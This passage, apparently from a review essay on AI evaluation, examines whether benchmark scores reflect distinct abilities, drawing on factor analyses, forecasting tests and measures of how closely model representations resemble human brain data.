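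The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted by parameter count alone, so size accounts for only part of the agreement. This is not surprising, because parameter count explained only 12 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in overall strength if one had better training data.

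In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion created by model size. But when Kearns kept the S-shaped transformation and left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The loss of the dominant factor therefore seems to be due to the transformation rather than the inclusion of size. The abilities these factors represent may also correlate with one another, so finding several large factors does not rule out a general ability behind them all.

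The structured model scored better than the version without size on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse on the other four measures of fit.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. On such a benchmark, a developer could report better safety just by training a more capable model. Desai and colleagues' later results suggest that this may be true of some safety benchmarks, such as BBQ, but not of others. Two tests that each correlate 0.9 with general ability must correlate at least 0.62 with each other. So in each of the many pairs of safety benchmarks that hardly agreed, at least one test must correlate less than 0.9 with general ability.

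If scores on a safety test correlate strongly with general capability, a gain on the test is poor evidence of progress in safety beyond what greater capability brings. The test may still be valid, since recognising a toxic comment, for example, requires understanding it, and stronger models may really be better at that.

### What a forecast has to beat

If a property is real and two tests measure it, results on one should help forecast results on the other. Researchers can check this by holding out one benchmark, fitting a statistical model to the rest, and predicting the held-out benchmark's scores. This check is stricter than describing scores already in the analysis, because a model that fits only the quirks of the known tests will forecast badly.

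Yet a forecast can succeed through general ability alone. In the invented example, Reading 2 predicts 64 per cent of the variation in Reading 1 (0.8 squared). A perfect measure of general ability, with no special information about reading, would predict just as much, so this figure alone is not good evidence that reading ability transfers. Using both predicts 71 per cent, and only the extra 7 points are evidence of something the two reading tests share beyond general ability.

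The forecast must therefore be more accurate than one based on the best available general score, calculated without the hidden test. Even then, the extra accuracy might come from a shared answer format or from more information about each model. To attribute the gain to the named property, researchers also need to show that adding another reading test improves the forecast more than adding an equally reliable test of something else in the same format. The models being forecast should come from families that weren't used to fit the forecast, since otherwise it can succeed because it was fitted to closely related models.

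Kearns held out each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks in turn, used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to learn how scores on that subtask depended on the estimated abilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

The structured model's lead over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both came from the same subtasks. Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. About 70 per cent of the lead comes from one subtask, which tests the order in which events happen.

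Both methods clearly beat parameter count, but Kearns did not compare them with a forecast from a single overall score, so the result provides little evidence about separate abilities. All 19 subtasks also use multiple choice and belong to one benchmark, so the experiment shows only that results carry over between parts of a benchmark, which is much easier than carrying over to another team's benchmark.

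### Economic benchmarks

Zhu did include an overall score. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model itself under one set-up. Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. One of these, GDPval, compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks, and another tests whether a model can carry out banking procedures correctly. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve, and some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings.

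Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, and first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real scores with same-sized tables of random numbers. A factor is kept only if it explains more variation than its counterpart in nearly all the random tables. Of the twelve units of variation, one per benchmark, the first factor explained 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first, general factor passed.

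Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, so Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. Again only one factor passed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. A hard coding test (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge that penalises false answers (0.69) also loaded mainly on that factor, both more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is at best a loose name for it.

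Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The table gives prediction errors in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark's scores, and R² is the share of the variation in those scores that the predictions explain.

| Information used in the forecast | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| First of the three factors | 0.95 | 0.11 |
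| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Three factors | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.44 | 0.80 |

A model's size and release date alone explained almost half of the variation. A plain average of its other scores explained 77 per cent. With the three factors, squared error was 0.037 lower than with that average (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), a reduction of roughly a sixth.

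Zhu rightly used a simple average as the baseline for the main comparison, since it is fairer than the first factor alone. Against the first factor, the three factors raise R² from 0.11 to 0.81, which exaggerates their advantage. This "dominant" factor forecasts much worse than the average, probably because Zhu calculated the factor scores for this test in a way that largely removes what the factors have in common, so the first one no longer represented general ability.

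The two results that Zhu presents as a disagreement are compatible, because the tests measure different things. The structural test shows no separate economic factor, while in the predictive test several factors forecast economic scores better than one index does. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect a second factor only if it is large enough to stand out from random numbers, whereas the predictive test can detect a small improvement in forecasts.

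The same method improved forecasts of the eight other benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the four economic ones, so the improvement is not specific to economic work. Zhu concludes that the whole set contains information that a single index misses. Each forecast of an economic benchmark could draw on the other three, and Zhu notes that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test. The improvement held for two linear forecasting methods, but two methods based on decision trees did much worse with three factors than with the average. The tree methods were less accurate to begin with, so this is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

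Zhu also describes a rival approach, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which compared new occupation-level benchmarks with generic ones as predictors of GDPval across ten models. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval at least as well as the generic ones. But they were compared with only one generic benchmark at a time, and the average of many benchmarks is usually a better predictor than any one of them.

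### Commonsense benchmarks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether four well-known commonsense benchmarks predict results on tasks that need common sense in a richer context. They ran 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on a revised version of each that drops or rewords faulty items. The eight contextualised tasks included working out what someone with a false belief would think (False Beliefs), judging whether a sequence of physical events makes sense (TRIP), and identifying kinds of sarcasm.

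Each benchmark's rank correlation with task accuracy averaged only 0.25 to 0.38 across the eight tasks. A typical model's rank differed by about six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task. Some of this is noise, since the smallest task had 31 items, which gives a score a standard error of up to 9 points. But noise alone would not easily explain why nearly all the significant positive correlations involved False Beliefs, TRIP or the sarcasm task.

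Revising the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. Three of the revised versions ranked models much as the originals had. The exception, WinoWhat, rewords WinoGrande's sentences and was a worse predictor. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. If the rewording kept the meaning, this is a large difference between two tests of the same property.

To remove the effect of overall model strength, Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations that controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With 23 models and at least seven control variables, however, a partial correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance even in a single comparison, so this result does not show that the commonsense benchmarks add nothing.

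They then forecast the results of each model family from the other five. The baseline forecast used model size and the three control tests, and a second forecast added the commonsense scores. Adding them raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. R² was negative for the sarcasm task and one other social task, with or without the commonsense scores.

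Predicting the same average score for every model gives an R² of zero, and a negative value is worse than that, so the commonsense scores had to beat a very weak baseline. The control tests covered grammar, graduate-level science, and advanced mathematics and logic. Many of the smaller models were probably close to guessing on the harder questions, which would make these tests a noisy measure of general ability. HellaSwag and the other commonsense tests may have improved the forecasts by measuring general ability better, rather than by measuring common sense.

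If Social IQA measures social common sense, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones. But across all pairs, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that the commonsense benchmarks predict a few tasks but are not good evidence of broad common sense, or of distinct kinds of it.

### Choosing the items that forecast best

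Unlike these studies, which used benchmarks unchanged, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) weights each question to improve the forecast. The study used 4,364 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. A model's score is the sum of the weights of the questions it answers correctly. Training adjusts the weights on pairs of models until the preferred model in each pair tends to have the higher score.

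Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the preferences with reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people, or another AI system, would rate more highly. The reward models judged answers to instructions that played no part in the weighting. The table shows rank correlations with these preferences for models above 30 billion parameters, after training only on smaller ones.

| Simulated preference (reward model) | Unweighted questions | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
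|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The unweighted score serves as a measure of overall ability, and the reweighted questions gave much more accurate forecasts. The overall score alone therefore does not explain the forecast's success. Similarity within model families may still explain part of it, because the training set can include smaller models from the same family as a large model.

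Better forecasts do not make the questions a test of helpfulness or honesty. A geometry problem can receive a high weight because the models that solve it also tend to write in a style that the reward model scores highly. The results for ArmoRM are almost the same for both properties, so the weights may reflect what that reward model scores highly in general. It would be useful to check whether weights learned for honesty predict honesty rankings better than they predict helpfulness rankings.

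The method also needs a lot of data, usually about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found groups of 20 or fewer models that worked nearly as well for almost every preference they tried, but only by testing many groups and keeping the ones that best predicted the larger models. They could not identify these groups in advance from the models' family or generation.

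## How likeness to human representations is measured, and why measures can differ

A model can give the same answers as a person and still reach them differently. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compares this to quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps. Researchers who use AI models to study the brain, or who hope that human-like processing will make models more robust, therefore also score models on how closely their representations resemble people's, and rank them by the result. These tests are benchmarks too, so Bowman and Dahl's question applies to them: is a model that is more human-like by one measure also more human-like by another?

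When a model processes a picture of a dog, each unit in a layer takes a value. The list of those values is the layer's representation of the picture. A brain region's representation might list the firing rates of neurons, or the signal from each voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan.

The two lists usually differ in length, and as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, no entry in a recording from the cortex corresponds to a particular dimension in a language model. But researchers can compare how the items relate to one another in the brain and in the model. If a brain region responds similarly to a dog and a wolf but very differently to a teapot, a model with human-like representations should do the same. This works for words as well as pictures. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used 180 concepts, which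 people saw as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words.

Muttenthaler and colleagues divide such a study into five choices: which items to use, which two systems to compare, what to record from each, how to turn the recordings into representations, and how to score the match. Most of the disagreement between measures comes from two of these, the human data and the method of comparison.

### The human data

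Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, describe most of the kinds of data in use for vision.

| Data | What researchers record | What a human-like model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | Activity in a chosen region | Respond to the same pictures with a corresponding pattern |
| Similarity judgements | How alike people find two items | Represent those items as close together |
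| Odd-one-out choices | Which of three pictures people reject | Keep the same two together |
| Errors on hard images | Which distorted pictures people misname | Fail on the same pictures |
| Shape bias | How people name a picture with the shape of one thing and the texture of another | Go by shape, as people do |
| Attention maps | Which parts of a picture people attend to | Rely on the same parts |

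A model's measured likeness to the brain can depend on which region was recorded. Brain-Score, a large collection of tests that compare models with brain recordings, has separate scores for the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. V1 is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex and responds to simple features such as edges, while IT is a late stage that matters for recognising objects. A model could resemble V1 closely and IT hardly at all. Some of the recordings come from monkeys, so a high neural score may be evidence of likeness to primates in general more than to humans in particular.

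Behavioural data are less direct evidence about representations. Errors depend both on how a model represents a picture and on how it turns that representation into a name. If a model and a person make different errors, at least one of these steps must differ, but matching errors don't show that either step is the same. Some agreement is also expected by chance. If a person and a model each name 80 per cent of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. They therefore agree on 68 per cent by chance, and error consistency counts only agreement beyond that.

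Odd-one-out choices test the representation more directly than attention maps do. A model can make the choice by finding the two pictures it represents as most similar and rejecting the third. Attention maps concern where the useful information is in a picture. Two people could look at the same part of a picture and still disagree about what the object resembles.

Even with one set of brain scans, researchers have to decide how to score a model. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compared every layer of each language model with each person's scans and kept the best layer's score. It divided the raw scores by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score to expect from data that noisy, so a raw score of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 becomes 0.5. This corrects for noise, as does dividing a correlation between two benchmarks by their reliability.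 Choosing the best layer is harder to justify if the choice and the final score use the same data, because a model with more layers has more chances of a high score by luck.

### Six ways to compare two representations

Call the model's representation of item i mᵢ and the human one hᵢ, and suppose there are n items.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used 96 pictures, half of them of animate things. For a brain region, it calculated the distance between the responses to every two pictures and put the results in a 96 × 96 table. It made another table for each model. There are 4,560 different pairs, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of 4,560 distances:

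RSA = correlation, over all pairs i and j, of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) with d(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The comparison doesn't require matching units to neurons, because the formula uses only the distances. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could be similar even though São Paulo is far larger.

The formula leaves two choices open. The distance d can be the straight-line distance, its square, or 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activity, as in the study of 96 pictures. The final correlation can be Pearson's r or Spearman's rho.

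Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. To get the inner product of two lists, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. First subtract each unit's average, then let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of mᵢ and mⱼ, and Lᵢⱼ that of hᵢ and hⱼ. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used for most of their experiments, is

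CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j. It ranges from 0 to 1. Items far from the average in both systems have large inner products, so they count for most.

Linear predictivity asks how well a linear map can turn the model's representation into the human one. After subtracting averages, find the table of weights B that makes the total error smallest. Then

R² = 1 − Σ|hᵢ − Bmᵢ|² / Σ|hᵢ|²

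where |·|² means the sum of the squared entries of a list. In practice researchers usually find B on some items and test it on others, and often calculate a score for each neuron or voxel and take the median. Linear predictivity also has a direction. A model that contains everything in the brain recording plus much else can predict the recording perfectly, although the recording cannot predict the model.

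Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey dozens of other measures, including three more that are common in comparisons with brains:

- Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap. Researchers often first move both sets to a common centre and scale them to the same size.
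- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k closest items to each item in both systems and calculates the share that they have in common.
- Unit matching pairs single units in the model with single neurons or voxels and averages the correlation within the pairs.

The measures differ mainly in which changes to a representation leave the score the same. The table shows this for changes to the model's representation, when RSA and nearest-neighbour measures use straight-line distances and Procrustes distance is calculated after centring and scaling.

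| Measure | Rotate all the points | Enlarge everything equally | Multiply one unit's values by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| RSA | Same score | Same score | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same score | Same score | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Same score | Same score | Changes |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Same score | Same score | Changes if the neighbours change |
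| Unit matching | Changes | Same score | Same score |

Renumbering the units changes none of the scores. Linear predictivity stays the same under any invertible linear change to the model, meaning any mixing and stretching of its units that another linear step could undo. For changes to the human representations, the score from the formula above stays the same only under rotation and scaling all dimensions equally.

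The measures in this table can't be ranked by strictness, because RSA penalises stretching but not rotation, and unit matching does the reverse. RSA's row depends on the chosen distance, however. If the distance is 1 minus the correlation, rotating the points generally changes the score.

### Four cards and two models

A small example shows how two sound measures can rank models in opposite orders even without noise. Suppose people see four cards: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. They represent the cards along two equally weighted dimensions, colour and shape, so the cards lie at the corners of a square.

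| Card | Human | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B: blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C: red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |
| D: blue circle | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (1.2, 1.2) |

Model M stretches the shape dimension tenfold. Model N keeps three cards in place and moves the blue circle a little further out.

Dividing M's second coordinate by ten gives the human coordinates exactly, so M's linear predictivity, measured by R², is 1.00. No linear map does this for N. The best one predicts the first human coordinate as 0.048 + 0.911x − 0.089y, where x and y are N's coordinates. Its predictions for the four cards are 0.048, 0.959, −0.041 and 1.034, and the true values are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 0.007, and by symmetry they are the same for the second coordinate, for a total of 0.014. Each human coordinate is half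 a unit from its average on every card, so the squared deviations add up to 2. R² for N is therefore 1 − 0.014/2, or 0.99.

For RSA, list the squared distances.

| Pair | Human | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 101 | 2.88 |
| B and C | 2 | 101 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 100 | 1.48 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 1.48 |

Pearson's r needs each column's distances from its own average, which is 1.33 for the human column, 67.33 for M and 1.64 for N. The squares of these differences add up to 1.33, 13,201 and 2.54. Multiplying the human differences by M's and adding up gives 67.33, and doing the same with N's gives 1.60. So

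r for M = 67.33 / √(1.33 × 13,201) = 0.51

r for N = 1.60 / √(1.33 × 2.54) = 0.87

M is the more human-like model by linear predictivity, but N is more human-like by RSA. M's lead in linear predictivity looks negligible partly because four cards are easy to fit. When each card is predicted by a map fitted to the other three, M still scores 1.00 and N falls to 0.88.

The other measures also give differing results. The next table adds a third model, R, which is the human square rotated by 45 degrees, so each of its units responds to a mixture of colour and shape.

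| Measure | M | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Pearson's r on squared distances | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Spearman's rho | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity from 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of the two nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unit matching | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

If we change only the final correlation in RSA from Pearson's r to Spearman's rho, M is slightly ahead again. Spearman's rho uses only the order of the distances, so the result doesn't depend on M's longest distances being a hundred times its shortest. Many published studies use Spearman's rho, including the one with 180 concepts, so the name "RSA" alone doesn't identify a measure.

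The name CKA can also refer to different calculations. Muttenthaler and colleagues list three ways to estimate the quantity behind it, and warn that the choice can greatly affect the score. With the version that leaves out each item's inner product with itself, M falls from 0.71 to 0.59, while N stays at 0.97. Such details matter most when there are many more units than items. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA is sensitive to the ratio of units to items and can indicate similarity that isn't there.

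Muttenthaler and colleagues give a more extreme example. One system devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another does the opposite. The two would be identical under regression, because both contain A and B and so a linear map can turn one into the other, but very dissimilar under RSA. If items' distances on A and on B are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two systems' tables of squared distances is only (99 × 1 + 1 × 99) / (99² + 1²), or 0.02.

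### Whether stretching should count

Much of the disagreement between RSA and linear predictivity arises because RSA depends on how strongly a system represents a distinction, while linear predictivity depends mainly on whether the system represents it at all.

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, and Kornblith and colleagues credit them with the argument that strength is irrelevant. Each layer of a network passes its activity to the next through a set of weights, so stretching the activity and shrinking the weights to compensate leaves the network's output exactly the same. On this view, M does not differ from the human representation in any way that matters, because whatever reads M can undo the stretch.

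Kornblith and colleagues reject this for two kinds of reason, the first of which is practical. They prove that a measure of this kind gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as there are items. In the card example, a linear map from three independent units plus a constant has four adjustable numbers for each human coordinate, which is enough to fit any four cards exactly. A model that placed the cards at random in three dimensions would therefore almost certainly score 1.00. Testing the map on new items prevents this, but the layers of modern networks often have thousands of units, and brain experiments may use only a hundred pictures.

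Kornblith and colleagues give other reasons for preferring a measure that ignores rotation and overall size but not stretching. Stretching affects training, because gradient descent, the usual training method, makes progress first along the directions in which the input varies most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar main directions of variation, so the strength of a distinction seems to be a stable result of learning. Distances between representations have also proved useful in other tasks, such as judging whether two images look alike.

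These reasons are convincing for comparisons between networks that learned by gradient descent, but less convincing for comparisons with a brain. A brain may learn differently, and the recorded strength of its signals depends partly on the recording method. A scan, for example, may pick up one signal better than another because of where the neurons lie. But ignoring strength can miss differences in behaviour. If M chose the odd one out among any three cards, it would always reject the one with the different shape, while a person, for whom colour and shape count equally, might as easily go by colour. M would still get a perfect score on linear predictivity.

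Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a similar case with real data. Most of the vision models in one study did not initially match people's similarity judgements well, but a learned linear transformation narrowed the gap. Whether those models had human-like representations depends on whether the transformation counts as part of the measurement or as a change to the model.

### One property or several

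"Human-like representation" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that a simple readout could recover the same facts from the model as from the brain, and M meets that standard perfectly. It can mean that the model places things close together when people find them similar, and by that standard N is usually the better model. It can also mean that single units respond as single neurons do, a test that Model R fails although its layout is exactly the human one. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls one-to-one matching of neurons the most stringent notion of similarity. But M does perfectly on a matching score based on correlations, so even a test that sounds strict can miss a large distortion.

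Anyone who expects a result to transfer between two measures must first say which property they mean. Klabunde and colleagues say researchers should decide which changed versions of a representation count as equivalent to the original, then use a measure whose score stays the same under exactly those changes. By this rule, linear predictivity and RSA can both be valid without agreeing, because they measure different properties. The reversal of M and N then does not contradict Bowman and Dahl, just as a disagreement between a reading test and an arithmetic test would not.

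This defence is too easy if researchers raise it only after two measures have disagreed. Cronbach and Meehl's caution about splitting a concept after the fact applies here too, and resemblance is especially easy to redefine. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* warns that a long enough search will find some mapping between any two patterns. A claim of human likeness means little unless it specifies which mappings were allowed. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* adds that no outside standard shows what a good similarity score would be, and that the choice among measures remains unsettled after a decade.

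Networks' behavior provides some outside evidence for checking a similarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, and the final step from representation to answer cannot explain the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. A measure that detects no difference at any layer has therefore missed one. This check works only when behavior differs, because two networks that behave alike may still have different representations.

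The choice of human data raises the same issue. V1 and IT have different functions, so a model that resembles one won't necessarily resemble the other. Similarly, we can't predict which blurred photographs a model will misname just from knowing that it relies on an object's shape. Ahlert and colleagues found mostly low correlations between such scores, and suggest that, if all the measures are sound, alignment with human perception "may best be thought of as a multidimensional concept". If some aren't, noise or faults in those tests could equally explain the low correlations.

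Several dimensions could still form one composite, as the five signs in the Apgar score do. Brain-Score does this by averaging neural and behavioural results. But an average needs justified weights, which would require a theory of which likenesses matter for which purposes. For example, Ahlert and colleagues ask whether a good IT score should count for less if the model does badly on V1 and V2, since it may have reached the right result in the wrong way.

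Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend no single measure because they think different measures are sensitive to different features and so "afford different inferences". A symmetric measure such as CKA is easy to interpret but cannot show which of two systems contains more information. A directional measure such as linear predictivity can, but it may treat two systems as equivalent even when they use most of their neurons for different purposes. Measures that don't fit a map between the systems may underrate their similarity when they hold the same information in slightly different codes, while even a linear map can be too flexible. Muttenthaler and colleagues advise using several measures where possible and checking whether the conclusion holds on all of them. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) similarly advises choosing a measure to suit the purpose of the comparison, not for its popularity.

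Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, make a stronger case for using several measures. Their proposed test checks whether a model is as close to a brain as another brain is, and they say that each measure of closeness creates a distinct test, for a different dimension of brain-likeness. They sort the measures by whether they compare whole populations of neurons or single units, and by whether they compare the overall layout or only near neighbours. A model might match a brain region's overall information, as measured by linear predictivity, but fail on unit matching. If the responses of single neurons are consistent across animals, that failure shows designers that their model lacks something real about the brain that they need to work on, and that they would have missed with linear predictivity alone.

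Feather and colleagues also argue that using several measures makes it harder for researchers to tune a model to the quirks of one. This is true only if researchers report all of them. Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, and a user who tries six can report only the one on which a favoured model does best. Naming the measure in advance would prevent this and would also make a disagreement informative. Feather and colleagues recommend that researchers allow only the narrowest class of mappings that suits their question, which would rule out linear predictivity for anyone studying how strongly a brain represents a distinction. For that question, M is a poor model of the human representation, and its perfect linear predictivity is not evidence against this.

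## Observed agreement among measures of human likeness

The card example used invented models, but Ahlert and colleagues looked for the same kind of disagreement among real vision models, using their scores on Brain-Score and in related projects. At the time, Brain-Score listed 241 models, but only 88 had results on every test that counts towards the overall score. Its behavioural tests already included error consistency and shape bias, and Ahlert and colleagues added odd-one-out choices and attention maps.

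In their largest comparison, which covered 80 models with results on all 69 measures, the average correlation between two measures was 0.198. If scores are roughly normal, two measures with this correlation would rank about 43 per cent of pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average correlation was 0.17 in one condensed version of the comparison (80 models) and 0.21 in another (42 models). Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between ordinary AI benchmarks.

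Some groups of measures agreed much better than this. Behavioural tests correlated strongly with one another, especially those that used the same dataset. Tests of V4 agreed more with each other than with other tests, and so did tests of IT. Within V1, the same was true of tests on texture and of tests on receptive field size, the area of the image a neuron responds to.

The two added measures did not fit this pattern. Scores on odd-one-out choices, a behavioural measure, agreed more closely with V1 scores than with other behavioural scores or IT scores. Attention-map scores did not correlate significantly with scores on any other measure.

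Both results come from only 42 models. Ahlert and colleagues corrected strictly for the number of comparisons, so a correlation had to be about 0.5 to count as significant, and most were smaller. Many of the models were also closely related. Thirteen were variants of one design, MobileNetV2, and another 12 came from two other families. The result for attention maps therefore rules out only a strong connection with the other measures.

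### Averaging neural and behavioural scores

Brain-Score ranks models by the plain average of their neural and behavioural scores. Behavioural scores accounted for 95.25 per cent of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores for 33.33 per cent. (These add up to more than 100 because the two are correlated.) For an average of two scores, these figures imply that the behavioural scores are about 3.7 times as spread out as the neural ones and that the two correlate at about 0.39. Because the two agree only loosely, the more variable behavioural scores largely determine the ranking, despite the equal official weights. The top two models on Brain-Score, a Convolutional Vision Transformer and a ResNeXt variant, ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

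Even the correlation of 0.39 may be too high. Many models lacked results on some tests, and one group had results on only five. Missing results probably lower both halves of the score together, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. Among models with the same number of results, behaviour accounted for even more of the overall score.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the scores. When they rescaled every measure to the same average and spread before averaging, the resulting ranking correlated 0.92 with the official one. Averaging each model's ranks instead gave a correlation of only 0.47, which means the two rankings disagree about roughly a third of all pairs of models. A claim that one model is more brain-like than another can therefore easily depend on the averaging rule. Ahlert and colleagues did not consider the changes dramatic, but they warned that studies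 relating brain-likeness to other quantities could be strongly affected.

### Several kinds of likeness, or faulty tests

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that human likeness has several dimensions, but this depends on all the measures being sound. The measures might also disagree because some of them are faulty. Both explanations may be partly true, and the correlations alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

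The best argument for several dimensions is that the agreement follows the anatomy. Random noise would weaken all the correlations, and would not by itself make tests of V4 agree with each other more than with tests of IT. A controlled experiment also found that neural and behavioural likeness respond differently to the same change. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying their size, design and training data, and scored them on Brain-Score tests of V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. The curves they fitted are

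behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. When C rises from a million to a hundred million, the predicted behavioural score goes from 0.39 to 0.54 and the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. In the long run the behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but very slowly. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far beyond any network in the experiment.

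Scaling up a network should therefore make its behaviour more human-like without making its internal activity more brain-like. The correlation between the two measures would also be lower among large networks, because their neural scores hardly differ.

However, part of the neural score doesn't depend on learning. Gokce and Schrimpf found that two families of convolutional networks, ResNets and EfficientNets, had high neural scores before any training. A network with random weights can't recognise objects, so the score must partly reflect the network's design. A high neural score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to see as primates do. This finding doesn't invalidate the neural tests, since the design itself may resemble the visual system.

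The best argument that the tests are faulty is that brain region and method vary together. In the tests that Gokce and Schrimpf used, the V1 and V2 data came from 315 texture images and about 100 neurons in each area. The V4 and IT data came from 2,560 other images and a different recording method, and the behavioural data came from 240 images. A model could match V1 better than IT because of the region, the images or the recordings. Campbell and Fiske would have wanted the same regions measured in several ways. Similarly, behavioural tests that share a dataset could agree because of the dataset rather than the property they are meant to measure.

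Some of the results are also hard to explain if every test is sound. When people choose the odd one out among photographs of objects, their choices depend largely on what the objects are, so it is hard to say what kind of likeness these choices would share with an early area like V1 more than with IT. V2 scores were much lower than those for the other areas, which Ahlert and colleagues thought could reflect either a lack of progress in modelling V2 or a badly calibrated test.

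Training networks to match human attention maps has improved their predictions of neural responses. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the responses of IT neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. This suggests that the two measures have something in common that Ahlert and colleagues' correlations across 42 models did not reveal, since those showed no significant correlation between attention maps and any other measure. However, the neural data came from only two monkeys, which each saw 14 pictures, and from neurons in areas chosen for their response to faces.

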